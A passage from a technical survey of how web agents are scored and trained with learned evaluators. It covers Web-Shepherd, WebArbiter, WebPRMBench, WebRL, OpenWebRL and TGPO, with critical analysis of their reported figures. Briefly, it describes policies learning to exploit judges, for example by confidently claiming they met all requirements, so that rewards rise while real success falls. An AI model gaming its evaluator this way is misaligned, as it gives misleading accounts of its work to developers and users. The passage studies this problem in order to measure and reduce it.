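The 8B model added 18 successes out of 165 tasks for the weaker agent and 13 for the stronger one, GPT-4o. With so few tasks, GPT-4o's gain could be partly luck, and its success rate on the GitLab tasks fell from 56.25% to 46.88%. The weaker agent's gain over using no evaluator was 10.9 points, which the abstract mistakenly describes as the gain over using GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator. The gain over GPT-4o-mini was 10.3 points, which is still large.

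Poor step scores can make an agent perform worse. GPT-4o did worse when GPT-4o-mini chose among its actions than it did on its own. When GPT-4o-mini scored its own actions without a checklist, the scores were so unreliable that its success rate fell to 15.75%.

In the errors Kim and colleagues examined, Web-Shepherd most often misjudged what an action would lead to, as with the useful scroll described earlier. It also misread the current page, often by ignoring the effects of earlier actions, and then rewarded the agent for repeating those actions. The other common error was checklist items that didn't fit the site, such as using a filter the site doesn't have.

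If a shop has no colour filter, the checklist item "filter by colour" will usually lower every candidate action's score by the same amount, so the ranking won't change. The item causes harm when a wrong action looks like progress on it. For example, the agent might get credit for clicking a "Colours" link that leads to a page about phone cases.

### WebArbiter's comparisons

*WebArbiter* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) replaced the checklist with principles that the reward model writes for the current page. Given two proposed actions, the model summarises the page, lists a few weighted principles, compares the actions against them and names the better one.

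In the cable task, the agent might have to choose between opening the cheapest cable's product page and adding the cable to the cart from the results page. WebArbiter could write that confirming the length matters most because the results page doesn't show it, and so choose to open the product page. The weights are only part of the written argument and aren't used to calculate a score, and in two of the published examples they add up to 90% and 110%.

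The team used Web-Shepherd's training data, which they count as 30,000 pairs. They first used 10,000 of these for distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a stronger one. OpenAI's o3 wrote principles, a comparison and the correct answer for each pair, and Qwen2.5-7B learned to reproduce them.

The model was then trained with reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs. It wrote seven comparisons for each pair, with a reward of +1 for the right answer and −1 for the wrong one, and GRPO made the higher-reward comparisons more likely. A penalty kept the model close to its distilled version. The reward depended only on the final answer, so a poor argument for the right action received the same reward as a good one.

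This format has a disadvantage for policy training, which often needs a score that can be compared across steps. WebArbiter picks the better of two actions, even if both are terrible, and gives no such score. The team used it only to guide agents as they carried out tasks and left policy training for later.

### WebPRMBench and the margin over GPT-5

To test WebArbiter, Zhang and colleagues built WebPRMBench, which has 1,150 steps, each with one correct action and four wrong ones. Of these steps, 707 come from Mind2Web, 201 from WebArena, 212 from WorkArena and 30 from AssistantBench, which uses live websites. For the other three sources besides Mind2Web, the correct actions come from successful agent attempts in AgentRewardBench, and annotators checked those attempts for detours.

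The main measure, best-of-N accuracy, counts a step as correct only if the right action beats all four wrong ones, which is much stricter than scoring each pair separately. GPT-5 was right on 82.1% of pairs. If its errors were independent, it would judge all four pairs correctly on only 45% of steps. Its actual best-of-N accuracy was 65.5%, so its errors must be concentrated on certain difficult steps.

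| Evaluator | Mind2Web | WebArena | AssistantBench | WorkArena | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 39.2% | 42.8% | 53.3% | 35.9% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.9% | 56.7% | 73.3% | 46.7% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5 | 62.4% | 71.6% | 63.3% | 64.6% | 65.5% |
| Web-Shepherd (8B) | 73.7% | 43.9% | 30.0% | 25.5% | 43.3% |
| WebArbiter (7B) | 89.5% | 68.7% | 70.0% | 70.2% | 74.6% |

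WebArbiter's average is 9.1 points above GPT-5's, but most of this lead comes from Mind2Web, whose websites supplied its training data. Its average lead over the other three groups is only 3.1 points, and one of those groups has just 30 steps. GPT-5 is ahead on WebArena. Matching GPT-5 on unfamiliar sites is still impressive for a 7B model.

Different ways of training the same model also show how little the Mind2Web score says about other sites:

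| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Mind2Web | WebArena | Average of all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 86.0% | 35.8% | 48.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with principles in the prompt | 88.0% | 46.3% | 58.8% |
| Distillation without principles, then reinforcement learning | 94.3% | 41.5% | 55.2% |
| Distillation with principles, then reinforcement learning | 89.5% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

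Reinforcement learning alone more than doubled accuracy on Mind2Web but made the model worse on WebArena than it was before training. Distillation without principles gave the best Mind2Web score but also left WebArena accuracy slightly below its starting point. Both models evidently learned something that works only on Mind2Web's examples, and one possible cause is where the written reasons came from. Writing principles first seems to protect against this, although the ablation can't show why.

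In live search on WebArena-Lite, WebArbiter chose among five proposed actions in a knockout tournament of paired comparisons. The agent succeeded on 40.5% of tasks with GPT-4o-mini and 47.0% with GPT-4o. According to Zhang and colleagues, this puts WebArbiter 6.2 and 6.4 points ahead of Web-Shepherd. (They average the success rates on five sites, so their figures for Web-Shepherd differ slightly from those above.)

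The results aren't directly comparable because the team copied Web-Shepherd's results from the earlier paper instead of running it again. WebArbiter's percentages also fit a set of 155 tasks rather than 165. Even if WebArbiter had failed all ten missing tasks, its success rates would have been 38.2% and 43.6%, higher than Web-Shepherd's.

Differences in setup are harder to rule out. Both teams tested GPT-4o as the agent with GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator. The agent's average success rate, calculated the same way for both teams, was 33.0% in the WebArbiter tests and 27.1% in the Web-Shepherd tests. That gap is almost as large as WebArbiter's lead with GPT-4o as the agent. With GPT-4o-mini in both roles, the two teams' results differ by less than one point, so WebArbiter's lead with this weaker agent is more convincing.

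### Do checklists break when a layout changes?

Zhang and colleagues argue that checklists fail when a page's layout or meaning changes, but they didn't measure this directly. A direct test would change the page's layout while keeping the task and available actions the same, then check whether the evaluator still chose correctly. In the cable task, for example, the colour filter could move from the side of the page into a drop-down menu. WebStep's self-hosted sites would suit this test because they render each page from a separate record of its state.

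Their evidence is Web-Shepherd's low accuracy on unfamiliar sites, plus two examples from GitLab, a site for managing software projects. In one example, the user wanted to create a milestone, which GitLab keeps under "Issues". Web-Shepherd's checklist had an item for finding the option under "Project information", so it gave credit for clicking there. In the other, the user wanted a particular merge request (a proposal to add code to a project). Web-Shepherd scored opening an unrelated merge request higher than searching for the right one, because opening any merge request appeared to satisfy the item "review merge request content".

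Both failures are real, but neither involves a changed layout. The milestone checklist was wrong about GitLab from the start, the same kind of error that Kim and colleagues had reported. That error does make the argument plausible, because Web-Shepherd writes its checklist without reading the page, so any item that names a menu will become wrong if the site moves the option. An item such as "create the milestone" would still be correct.

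Web-Shepherd's accuracy also differs between benchmarks in a way that is hard to explain. With its own checklists, the 8B model chose correctly on 94.2% of WebRewardBench's WebArena steps, but on only 43.9% of WebPRMBench's. On Mind2Web, where both benchmarks have 707 steps, accuracy fell only from about 77% to 74%. Both WebArena sets use the same kind of sites, so a change of layout probably doesn't explain the 50-point drop. WebPRMBench's rejected actions might be harder to rule out, or its correct ones might be harder to recognise because they come from agents rather than people. The way the WebArbiter team ran Web-Shepherd could also have contributed.

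WebPRMBench doesn't predict success in live search very well either. GPT-4o-mini scored 56.7% on the benchmark's WebArena steps, well above Web-Shepherd, but guided agents much less effectively than Web-Shepherd on WebArena-Lite. On WebArena-Lite's store administration tasks, Web-Shepherd did better than WebArbiter with one agent and equally well with the other. Checklists may be a weakness on some sites, but the results don't show that layout changes are the reason.

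WebArbiter also has trouble with interface semantics. In one case, it preferred hovering over a "To-Do List" link to clicking it, because hovering seemed safer and might reveal more information. The accessibility tree doesn't record that hovering did nothing.

In another case, the agent described its action as clicking "Set status" but gave the number 6780 instead of the button's actual number, 6678. WebArbiter had listed "correct element reference" among its principles, yet it wrote that the reference was correct. Like the outcome judges in AgentRewardBench, it accepted the agent's description without checking the page. Its written reasons did make the mistake easy for a person to find.

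### Predicting what an action will do

Another way to score an action is to predict its result first. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) uses a world model to predict the next page from the current page and an action. An evaluator then compares both the actions and their predicted results. This addresses Web-Shepherd's difficulty anticipating an action's results.

Earlier world models learned to predict the next page as either a summary or a full accessibility tree. Both kinds of prediction can be accurate without helping the agent choose an action. If the agent is deciding between clicking "Add to Cart" and clicking the product's title, the summary "the shop's page updates" fits both. A full tree may include the change in the cart counter, but it is hard to find among hundreds of unchanged lines.

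The researchers rewarded the world model for predictions that distinguish one action's result from another's. In recorded attempts on WebArena's sites, they found 7,730 points where attempts took different actions from the same page. The world model, built on Qwen3-8B, predicts the result of one action. A judge running on Qwen3-32B then reads the prediction and two real pages, one reached by that action and one by another. The world model gets a reward if the judge picks the page that the action led to. The judge doesn't receive the action or the original page, so the prediction has to contain enough detail to identify the right one.

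On new examples, the judge picked the right page 80.8% of the time with the new model and 74.5% with the best earlier world model. A model trained on the same data to write the full tree reached 47.8%, slightly below guessing. The new model also led when GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 acted as the judge, so its advantage didn't depend on one judge. Its lead shrank to about three points with Llama.

The predictions helped evaluators choose actions. On WebPRMBench, a reward model trained to name the better action without writing reasons averaged 55.8% best-of-N accuracy. Adding predictions from an earlier world model, WebWorld, raised this to 67.6%, and using the new model's predictions instead raised it to 72.7%. That is close to WebArbiter's 74.6%, though the evaluator was trained without distilled reasons or reinforcement learning. On WorkArena, however, WebWorld's predictions were slightly more useful,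 perhaps because the new model had trained only on WebArena's sites.

In live search on WebArena-Lite, GPT-4o succeeded on 13.94% of tasks when it proposed one action at a time. When it proposed five actions and chose among them itself, it succeeded on 21.82%, and adding predictions raised this to 28.48%. The comparison is fair because all three settings used the same software. But even the best result is below the 31.52% that GPT-4o reached without any search in the Web-Shepherd tests, so success rates from different papers are weak evidence of which evaluator is better.

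A world model can base its predictions only on the page and what it has learned about similar sites. It may have learned that "Add to Cart" usually changes the counter, but still fail to predict that this shop has just sold its last cable.

### How closely judges match people

Wang and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison with human judgments of single steps. OSWorld-Pro covers desktop software rather than websites, with 305 tasks and 2,814 subgoals that the agent must complete in order. For every step, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether it was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether the step completed it. A second person labelled the same steps independently, which gives a human standard for comparison.

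The scores below are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" so the rarer answer counts as much as the more common one. Each question counts only if the answers to the earlier ones were correct. The judge is GPT-5.6-Sol at two levels of reasoning.

| Question about each step | Second person | Judge, maximum reasoning | Judge, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 98.4 | 97.0 | 94.5 |
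| Is the subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 | 67.5 |
| Did the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 | 69.5 |
| Did the step complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 | 67.8 |

With maximum reasoning, the judge was almost as good as a person at recognising a completed subgoal but much worse at recognising progress. This is a problem for step scoring because most steps don't complete a subgoal, so their scores depend on progress. Some of the disagreement arises because progress can be ambiguous, as when an agent adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug. Even so, people agreed with each other far more than the judge agreed with them.

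The test was also easier in one respect than the task Web-Shepherd and WebArbiter perform. The judge received the screenshots of the whole run at once, so it could use later pages to assess an earlier step, which an evaluator choosing the next action can't do. The study covers only three GPT-5.6 models because the others couldn't process requests of that size, so it doesn't show how well other model families would do.

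The judge's errors on feasibility were mostly failures to recognise infeasible subgoals. Annotators considered the subgoal infeasible in 15.3% of cases, while the judge did so in 9.7% without reasoning and 5.1% with maximum reasoning. Wang and colleagues point out that an option can seem missing until someone opens the right submenu, so a judge may continue to rate a subgoal as feasible for too long. Agents can also persist too long. Claude Sonnet 5 took an average of 39.8 steps on each infeasible subgoal it attempted, compared with 9.5 for Claude Opus 5. A step evaluator could prevent many of these steps by recognising infeasible subgoals, but this judge missed most of them.

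## Training an agent on the evaluator's scores

Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts and succeeds in 200. The table shows how many attempts each evaluator would pass, given the error rates that Rosset and colleagues measured on their internal set.

| Evaluator | False positive rate | False negative rate | Attempts passed | Real successes among them | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge (GPT-4o) | 0.45 | 0.24 | 512 | 152 (30%) | 0.31 |
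| WebJudge (o4-mini) | 0.22 | 0.33 | 310 | 134 (43%) | 0.45 |
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | 0.01 | 0.32 | 144 | 136 (94%) | 0.67 |

In filtered behaviour cloning, the policy imitates every attempt the evaluator passes. Without an evaluator, 20% of the imitated attempts would be successes, so WebVoyager's judge improves the data only slightly. The Universal Verifier rejects a third of the successes, but 94% of the attempts it passes are successes. That figure is probably too high, because its developer tuned the verifier on these same attempts. With its error rates on the Browserbase set (0.08 false positive and 0.31 false negative), it would pass 202 of 1,000 attempts, and 68% of those would be successes.

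The reward gap matters more for reinforcement learning. A success earns a reward of 1 with probability $1 - \text{FNR}$, and a failure earns it with probability FPR. If the policy succeeds in a share $p$ of its attempts, its average reward is

$$p(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-p)\,\text{FPR} = \text{FPR} + (1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR})\,p$$

The gap multiplies $p$, so with WebVoyager's judge, an improvement of 10 points in real success raises the average reward by only 3.1 points. If the errors are random, the average reward still rises whenever real success does, so training still tends to increase real success. It does so more slowly because chance variation in the rewards makes each improvement harder to detect. The number of attempts needed to detect a small improvement is proportional to $q(1-q)$ divided by the square of the gap, where $q$ is the share of attempts that the evaluator passes. In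 this example, detecting the same improvement would take about 16 times as many attempts with WebVoyager's judge as with a perfect evaluator, 6.6 times as many with WebJudge and 1.7 times as many with the Universal Verifier.

Groups in which every attempt fails cause an additional problem for GRPO. A perfect evaluator would give every attempt in such a group the same score, and GRPO would ignore the group. If errors are independent, WebVoyager's judge would give mixed scores to 93% of all-failure groups of five, and training would reinforce some failures over others. The Universal Verifier would give mixed scores to 5% of them.

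### Errors that follow a pattern

Random errors in the evaluator's scores average out over many attempts, but errors that favour a particular behaviour train the policy to repeat it. Suppose a judge passes 5% of failed attempts that end with a plain report, but 60% of those that end by listing the requirements and confidently claiming that the agent met them all. A policy that keeps failing the task can then raise its average reward from 0.05 to 0.60 by adding the list. Training makes the list more common because it appears more often in rewarded attempts, even if the policy has no intention to deceive.

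False negatives can also change what the policy learns. If a judge receives only the last few screenshots, it may mark a correct attempt as failed because it ended on the home page. The policy would then learn to finish on the cart page, which is harmless and even useful. But if the judge can't follow a site's advanced search and fails attempts that use it, the policy will learn to avoid a good tool.

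The judge's error rates also shift as the policy changes. Suppose half of an agent's failures are obvious, such as browsing the shop's blog, and the judge passes 5% of these. The other half are near misses, such as the 1.8 m cable, and it passes 39% of them. Its overall false positive rate is 22%. Once training has removed the obvious failures, the rate rises to 39%, although the judge hasn't changed. A developer therefore has to measure the rates again on recent attempts by the policy in training.

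One way to reduce errors is to require several evaluators to agree. *Fara-1.5* (2026), a paper on computer-use agents, describes a system that keeps an attempt for training only if it passes three checks. On live websites, the correctness check requires a process score of at least 0.8 from the Universal Verifier. A second verifier must rate the attempt's efficiency at 4 or higher, and a third rejects the attempt if the agent continued past a point where it should have asked the user. Because the correctness check uses the process score, it would admit the earlier cable attempt with the unwanted warranty, which scored 0.83. It would also admit the attempt that ended at a login wall, which is useful if the aim is to teach agents what to do when a site blocks them.

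### WebRL's trained reward model

In *WebRL*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) were among the first to train web agents by reinforcement learning on a reward model's judgments. They used WebArena's sites, which had only about 1,000 training instructions with reference solutions, so they generated new instructions from the ones the agent had failed in the previous training phase. The new tasks had no checking programs, so the team trained a language model to judge the agent's attempts.

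The reward model receives the instruction, the list of past actions and the HTML of the final page. The reward is 1 if the model assigns a higher probability to "YES" than to "NO", and 0 otherwise. Like the judge by Pan and colleagues, the model misses evidence that appeared only on an earlier page.

Training on a new set of tasks in each phase can make a policy forget what it learned before. WebRL limits this with a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's action probabilities have moved from those of the previous phase. From the team's equations, the best policy under this penalty is

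$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\; e^{A(s,a)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the previous phase's policy, $A(s,a)$ is how much action $a$ improves the expected result from state $s$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If an action has an advantage of 0.2, a $\beta$ of 0.1 lets its probability grow about sevenfold, while a $\beta$ of 1 lets it grow by only 22%. The penalty also limits how far the policy can shift towards actions that the reward model wrongly scores highly. WebRL also retrains on earlier attempts, and works best with those of moderate difficulty for the current policy.

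WebRL training raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on WebArena-Lite from 4.8% to 42.4%, or from 8 tasks to 70. GLM-4-9B, another small open model, went from 6.1% to 43%, and the 70B version of Llama reached 49.1%. Programs score this benchmark, so the measured gains don't depend on the reward model's judgments. GPT-4o scored 13.9% in the same comparison, but it reached 31.5% on this benchmark with the software used in the Web-Shepherd tests, which makes the comparison with GPT-4o less convincing. WebRL's agents were trained and tested on the same five sites, so the results are little evidence of how well they would do on unfamiliar ones.

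### OpenWebRL on live websites

OpenWebRL (Yang et al., June 2026) uses reinforcement learning on live websites to train a policy that reads screenshots. Yang and colleagues started from WebGym's 292,000 tasks and removed near duplicates, tasks on unstable sites and tasks that overlapped with their test benchmarks, leaving about 2,200 for reinforcement learning.

The team first trained their main policy, Qwen3-VL-4B, to imitate 412 attempts by a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, on 70 websites. The larger model had attempted each task in a bigger set four times, and GPT-4.1 had judged the results. The team kept the shortest successful attempt at each task and limited the number of tasks per site.

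In the reinforcement learning stage, rules settle the clear cases and a judge the rest:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if repeated format errors end the attempt} \\ 0 & \text{if it breaks the format, fails to finish or gives no answer} \\ 1 \text{ or } 0 & \text{otherwise, according to the judge} \end{cases}$$

The judge, GPT-4.1 by default, reads the instruction, the final answer, three recent screenshots and the list of actions, along with short messages from the browser software about what each action did. An agent that puts the right cable in the cart but never signals that it has finished gets 0. If the judge times out, the software drops the attempt from training so that the timeout doesn't count against the policy.

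OpenWebRL's policy makes five attempts at each task. The system discards any group whose attempts all got the same score, and continues until it has 48 mixed groups. This made training more stable, but if the judge wrongly passes one attempt in a group that all failed, the group counts as mixed and the filter keeps it. Unlike WebRL, OpenWebRL has no KL penalty and only clips each update to limit how much a batch of attempts can change the policy.

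Training first allowed 15 steps per attempt and later 30. Each GPT-4.1 verdict cost about 1.3 cents.

The table shows success rates as percentages. DeepShop is a set of 150 shopping tasks, each with several requirements, much like the cable task.

| Model | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, before training | 52.6 | 32.0 | 33.3 | 39.3 |
| After imitating 412 attempts | 60.2 | 47.0 | 48.7 | 52.0 |
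| After reinforcement learning, GPT-4.1 as judge | 74.1 | 67.0 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| After reinforcement learning, the team's 8B judge | 68.9 | 67.3 | 68.7 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, the teacher | 66.4 | 63.7 | 56.7 | 62.3 |
| Fara-7B | 73.5 | 34.1 | 26.2 | 44.6 |

The 4B policy ended up outperforming the model it had imitated, which is nearly 60 times its size. Reinforcement learning added more than imitation did, but the imitation stage was necessary for hard tasks. On Online-Mind2Web's hard tasks, reinforcement learning raised success by 22.3 points after imitation and by only 2.3 points without it. We'd expect this, since a policy trained with GRPO learns nothing from tasks it always fails. A policy that first imitated 1,900 attempts ended up worse than one that first imitated 412 more carefully selected ones.

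All these success rates come from language-model judges, so the agents could partly be getting better at satisfying judges. WebVoyager's lenient judge scored the WebVoyager column, and Fara-7B's rate there roughly halved under the Universal Verifier. Yang and colleagues also report that their agent succeeds on over 90% of tasks if it gets four tries, but this is weak evidence because a judge with a false positive rate of 0.45 and independent errors would pass at least one of four failed attempts 91% of the time. The judges also miss some successes. Of 100 failed attempts the team examined, 9 involved unclear tasks or judging errors, and 51 involved blocked access or other problems with the environment.

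Starting from the same policy, Yang and colleagues also compared GRPO with filtered behaviour cloning, which they repeated on fresh attempts as the policy changed. Success on Online-Mind2Web fell steadily to below 30% with cloning and rose above 50% with GRPO (excluding attempts cut short by technical failures). The cloning run also lacked the filter for mixed groups, so the algorithm isn't the only difference.

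Bai and colleagues got a better result from an equivalent method. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B only on attempts their judge had passed, and success on WebGym's test tasks rose from 26.2% to 42.9%. So filtered cloning can work on live sites. WebGym's rubrics may explain the better result by keeping more failed attempts out of the training data, but neither team tested this.

### Replacing GPT-4.1 with a smaller judge

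Yang and colleagues trained their own 8B judge to reproduce GPT-4.1's reasons and verdicts on 12,500 of the policy's attempts. On 500 other attempts from different stages of training, it agreed with GPT-4.1 89.8% of the time, with an F1 score of 92.1%. These two figures imply that GPT-4.1 judged roughly 65% of the attempts successful and that kappa was about 0.78.

That is good agreement with GPT-4.1, but it can't reveal errors that both judges make. The team's test on AgentRewardBench is more informative about such errors because that benchmark has human labels.

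| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebRL's 8B judge | 72.8% | 72.5% | 72.7% |
| WebJudge-7B | 75.7% | 58.0% | 65.6% |
| WebJudge, GPT-4o | 73.7% | 71.2% | 72.4% |
| Simple judge, GPT-4o, final screenshot | 68.1% | 80.3% | 73.7% |

Yang and colleagues claim the best overall F1 and recall for their judge, but in their own table GPT-4o's simple judge scores higher on both. Their judge is still useful because it comes close to GPT-4o with only 8B parameters. It was also at a disadvantage, because these attempts include unfamiliar types of action and lack the browser messages it was trained to use. Even so, about 27% of the attempts it judged successful had failed.

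Training on the small judge's rewards gave almost the same average result as training on GPT-4.1's. However, the score was 5.2 points lower on WebVoyager (about 31 of 595 tasks) and 4.7 points higher on DeepShop (7 of 150 tasks). The DeepShop gain could easily be due to chance, but the WebVoyager loss may be real.

When the team used Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model of the same size, as the judge without this training, the policy earned higher rewards than with the other judges but succeeded much less often in tests, because it had learned to exploit the judge's errors. A milder version of this pattern appeared when the team updated the policy three times on each batch of attempts instead of twice. Rewards stayed high, but test success peaked early and then declined.

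### Learning from partly successful attempts

Agents rarely succeed at hard tasks, so keeping only complete successes leaves little to train on. In *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-Grained Evaluation*, Logeswaran, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 150,000 attempts by two Llama models. Only about 16,000 were complete successes, so they looked for attempts that began well.

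For each task, a language model lists the constraints and their required values, such as a location, a start date and an end date for a hotel search. After any step, a judge can read the current page and work out the value of each constraint. The constraint satisfaction rate (CSR) is the share that match:

$$\text{CSR}(o_t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{value of constraint } i \text{ on page } o_t = \text{required value}\right]$$

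The software finds the first step where the CSR peaks, keeps the attempt up to that point and discards the rest. In one hotel search, the first two actions set the destination and date correctly, but the third undid some of this when the agent should have clicked "search". Only the first two actions went into the training data.

If the agent says it has finished too early, the software rewrites the task to match what the agent did. For example, one agent had to find a hotel in New Orleans for three people on a certain date, but it set only the city and date. The rewritten task is only to search with that city and date, so the agent was right to stop there.

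About 65,000 attempts had a usable beginning, four times the number of complete successes. Together they supplied 300,000 steps. To reduce errors, the team kept only examples on which two judge models agreed. If two judges each had WebJudge's error rates from the first table and made independent errors, requiring agreement would raise the share of real successes among passed attempts from 43% to 70%. It would also cut the number of passed attempts from 310 to 129. Real judges often make the same errors, so the benefit is likely to be smaller.

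This method suits booking sites, which usually repeat the city, dates and number of guests on every page. It would work less well on the cable task, because the judge is given only the current page. The cart page shows that the cable is black and 2 m long, but not that it was the cheapest, so a fully correct attempt might never reach a CSR of 1.

Partial credit can also keep a mistake in the training data. If the user wants a 2 m cable and the agent puts the black 1.8 m one in the cart, the attempt may meet more constraints at the end than at any earlier step, so the software would keep all of it. Rewriting the task without the length makes it correct to stop there. But if the earlier steps keep the original instruction, the policy also learns to open a 1.8 m cable when the user wants 2 m.

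The team trained Mistral Small, a 24B model, to imitate the selected steps and tested it on BookingArena, its own set of 120 tasks on 20 live travel sites. The trained model succeeded on 29.9% of tasks, compared with 33.0% for OpenAI's Operator, 26.7% for UI-TARS and 16.8% for Claude's computer-use agent of October 2024. Its lead over UI-TARS is about four tasks. GPT-4o scored the test using the same kind of constraints that were used to select the training data, which may have favoured the trained model. The comparisons are also between whole systems, so they don't measure how much the partial attempts contributed.

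### Step rewards from merged attempts

Cutting an attempt short removes bad steps at the end but not in the middle. *TGPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares attempts at the same task to find which individual steps helped. It trains on recorded attempts, each labelled as a success or a failure.

If we copy that label to every step, the same action can be labeled right in one attempt and wrong in another. For example, two agents might both sort the cables by price, but then one opens the 2 m cable and the other opens the 1.8 m one, so sorting gets contradictory labels. In the raw attempts, such conflicts affected 38.7% of the labels for Online-Mind2Web and 27.0% for C-WebShop, the team's set of 50 tasks on the Chinese shopping site Taobao.

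TGPO merges the attempts into a tree. It treats two pages as the same node if their URLs match, ignoring unimportant parameters, and either the screenshots are identical or the agents have taken the same effective actions since the URL last changed. In the example, the sorted results page becomes a single node with two branches.

Each action then gets a reward made of four parts. It gets +1 if a vision-language model confirms that the page changed as expected, and +1 if its format is valid. It loses 1 if it leads the agent in a circle. The last part measures progress:

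$$R_{\text{subgoal}} = \frac{\text{fewest steps from start to goal}}{\text{steps taken so far} + \text{fewest steps still needed}}$$

Suppose the shortest route in the cable task takes 8 steps and the agents have taken 4. Opening the 2 m cable leaves 3 steps, for a progress score of 8/8 = 1. Opening the 1.8 m cable adds two steps, one to open it and one to go back, for a score of 8/10 = 0.8. The team multiplies the progress score by a number between 2 and 5. With a multiplier of 3, the total rewards are 5.0 and 4.4.

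The two actions become a preference pair for DPO. TGPO weights each pair by the difference between the two rewards divided by the standard deviation of all rewards at that node. Chen and colleagues intend this to focus training on the most important decisions, but the published formula can't do that when a node has only two branches. Rewards of 5.0 and 4.4 have a standard deviation of 0.3, which gives a weight of 2. Rewards of 5.0 and 2.0 also give a weight of 2, although the difference between them is five times as large.

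| Training method | What labels each step | Online-Mind2Web | C-WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | The attempt's outcome | 27.1% | 72.9% |
| KTO-Tree | The merged tree | 34.4% | 77.6% |
| DPO, after imitation | The merged tree | 34.0% | 72.1% |
| TGPO, after imitation | The merged tree, with weights | 38.4% | 78.6% |

KTO trains on single examples marked as desirable or undesirable, so it needs no pairs. The comparison between KTO and KTO-Tree is the best evidence that step labels help, since the two differ mainly in where the labels come from. KTO-Tree scores 7.3 points higher on Online-Mind2Web (about 22 of 300 tasks) and 4.7 points higher on C-WebShop (about two of 50). Chen and colleagues report an 11.3-point gain for TGPO over KTO, but this combines the effects of several changes, because TGPO started from a policy already trained by imitation. They also don't describe a separate set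 of training tasks, so some of the improvement may be specific to tasks the policy had practised.

The tree depends on recognising when two pages represent the same state. Suppose one agent puts the wrong cable in the cart and returns to the sorted results, while another reaches the same results with an empty cart. The software would merge the two pages because their addresses match and neither agent has acted since the page loaded. But the same clicks would then lead to success for the agent with the empty cart and failure for the other.

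### Rewards from a learned step evaluator

TGPO computes its step rewards from recorded attempts and a check on whether the page changed as expected. A reward model that scores any step on any site would be more flexible, but the Web-Shepherd and WebArbiter studies used their models to choose among proposed actions, not to train the policy.

In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) did the same with an 8B model for several kinds of agent task, including purchases in the simulated shop WebShop. To label a state, they had an agent continue from it several times and averaged the final rewards. If 6 of 10 continuations from the sorted results page succeed, that page is worth about 0.6. The reward model learns to predict these averages. A simulated shop can return to the same state for every continuation, which a live shop can't.

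On WebShop, using this model to choose the best of five complete attempts raised a fine-tuned agent's score from 61.4 to 71.0, and using it to search step by step raised the score to 75.3. Choosing among five attempts with a similar model trained only on final rewards gave 66.4, so the step labels seem to have helped. Xia and colleagues also give a reason to keep the reward model separate from the policy. In their tests, fine-tuning the policy on one kind of task made it worse at others, whereas a reward model trained on one kind mostly helped with the others.

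None of these results shows whether a policy trained on learned step scores would beat one trained on outcomes alone. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) comes closer, finding that policy training was less successful without step rewards. But those rewards come from the internal state of synthetic websites, so they don't have the errors of a learned model.

Learned step scores might also add little on short tasks. OpenWebRL trained its policy on outcome rewards alone, and the average attempt fell from 14.0 steps to 8.9. Hu and colleagues describe longer tasks, where an attempt takes 50 to 200 steps and earns a single reward at the end.

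Adding up a learned model's step scores would also create a bad incentive. In the earlier example, Web-Shepherd gave a score of 0.425 for sorting the black cables by price. If an agent could collect about that much at every step, ten pointless steps would earn 4.25, more than the 1 it gets for finishing. Qi and colleagues cite a result from 1999 by Ng and colleagues that suggests a solution, which is to reward the change in a state's score instead of the score itself:

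$$r'(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + \phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary reward and $\phi$ is the score of a state. Ten steps that leave the score at 0.425 now earn nothing, and an agent whose score rises by 0.2 and then falls by 0.2 gains nothing overall from the two changes. If every finished attempt ends with the same $\phi$, these additions leave the best policy unchanged even when the scores are wrong, though bad scores can still slow learning. Web-Shepherd scores proposed actions rather than states, so a developer would have to adapt it before using it this way.

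## Training an agent on the evaluator's written feedback

Suppose an agent working on the cable task sorts the results by price and puts the first black cable in the cart. An outcome reward of 0 doesn't identify the mistake. An evaluator that writes reasons could return "The cable in the cart is 1 m; the length filter was never applied," which identifies both the error and its likely cause. Developers can use this feedback in at least four ways, only some of which train the agent.

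### Four uses of one message

The simplest way to use the message is to put it in the agent's next prompt. The agent can then remove the 1 m cable, apply the filter and finish the task, but its weights don't change, so it may skip the filter again next time. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that use text as feedback, mainly distinguishes between text the agent reads while working and text used to train it. The first usually affects only one attempt, unless the agent saves it as a note, while the second affects everything the agent does afterwards.

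A developer can also reduce the message to a score. Under the rubric used earlier, a cable that is too short might get the same score, 0.6, as a white one, so the policy needs many attempts to learn that the length was the problem.

Another option is to have the agent try again with the message in its prompt, and then train it on the corrected attempt. If the message stays in the prompt during training, the agent practises following corrections. Users will need it to apply the filter without being told, and it practises that when the developer removes the message.

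The last use involves a teacher, which is a copy of the model that also reads the message. The teacher goes through the original attempt and computes how likely it would have been to choose each action. On the results page, the policy might give the length filter a probability of 10% and the teacher 70%. Training moves the policy's probabilities towards the teacher's, although the policy never reads the message. A common way to write the loss is

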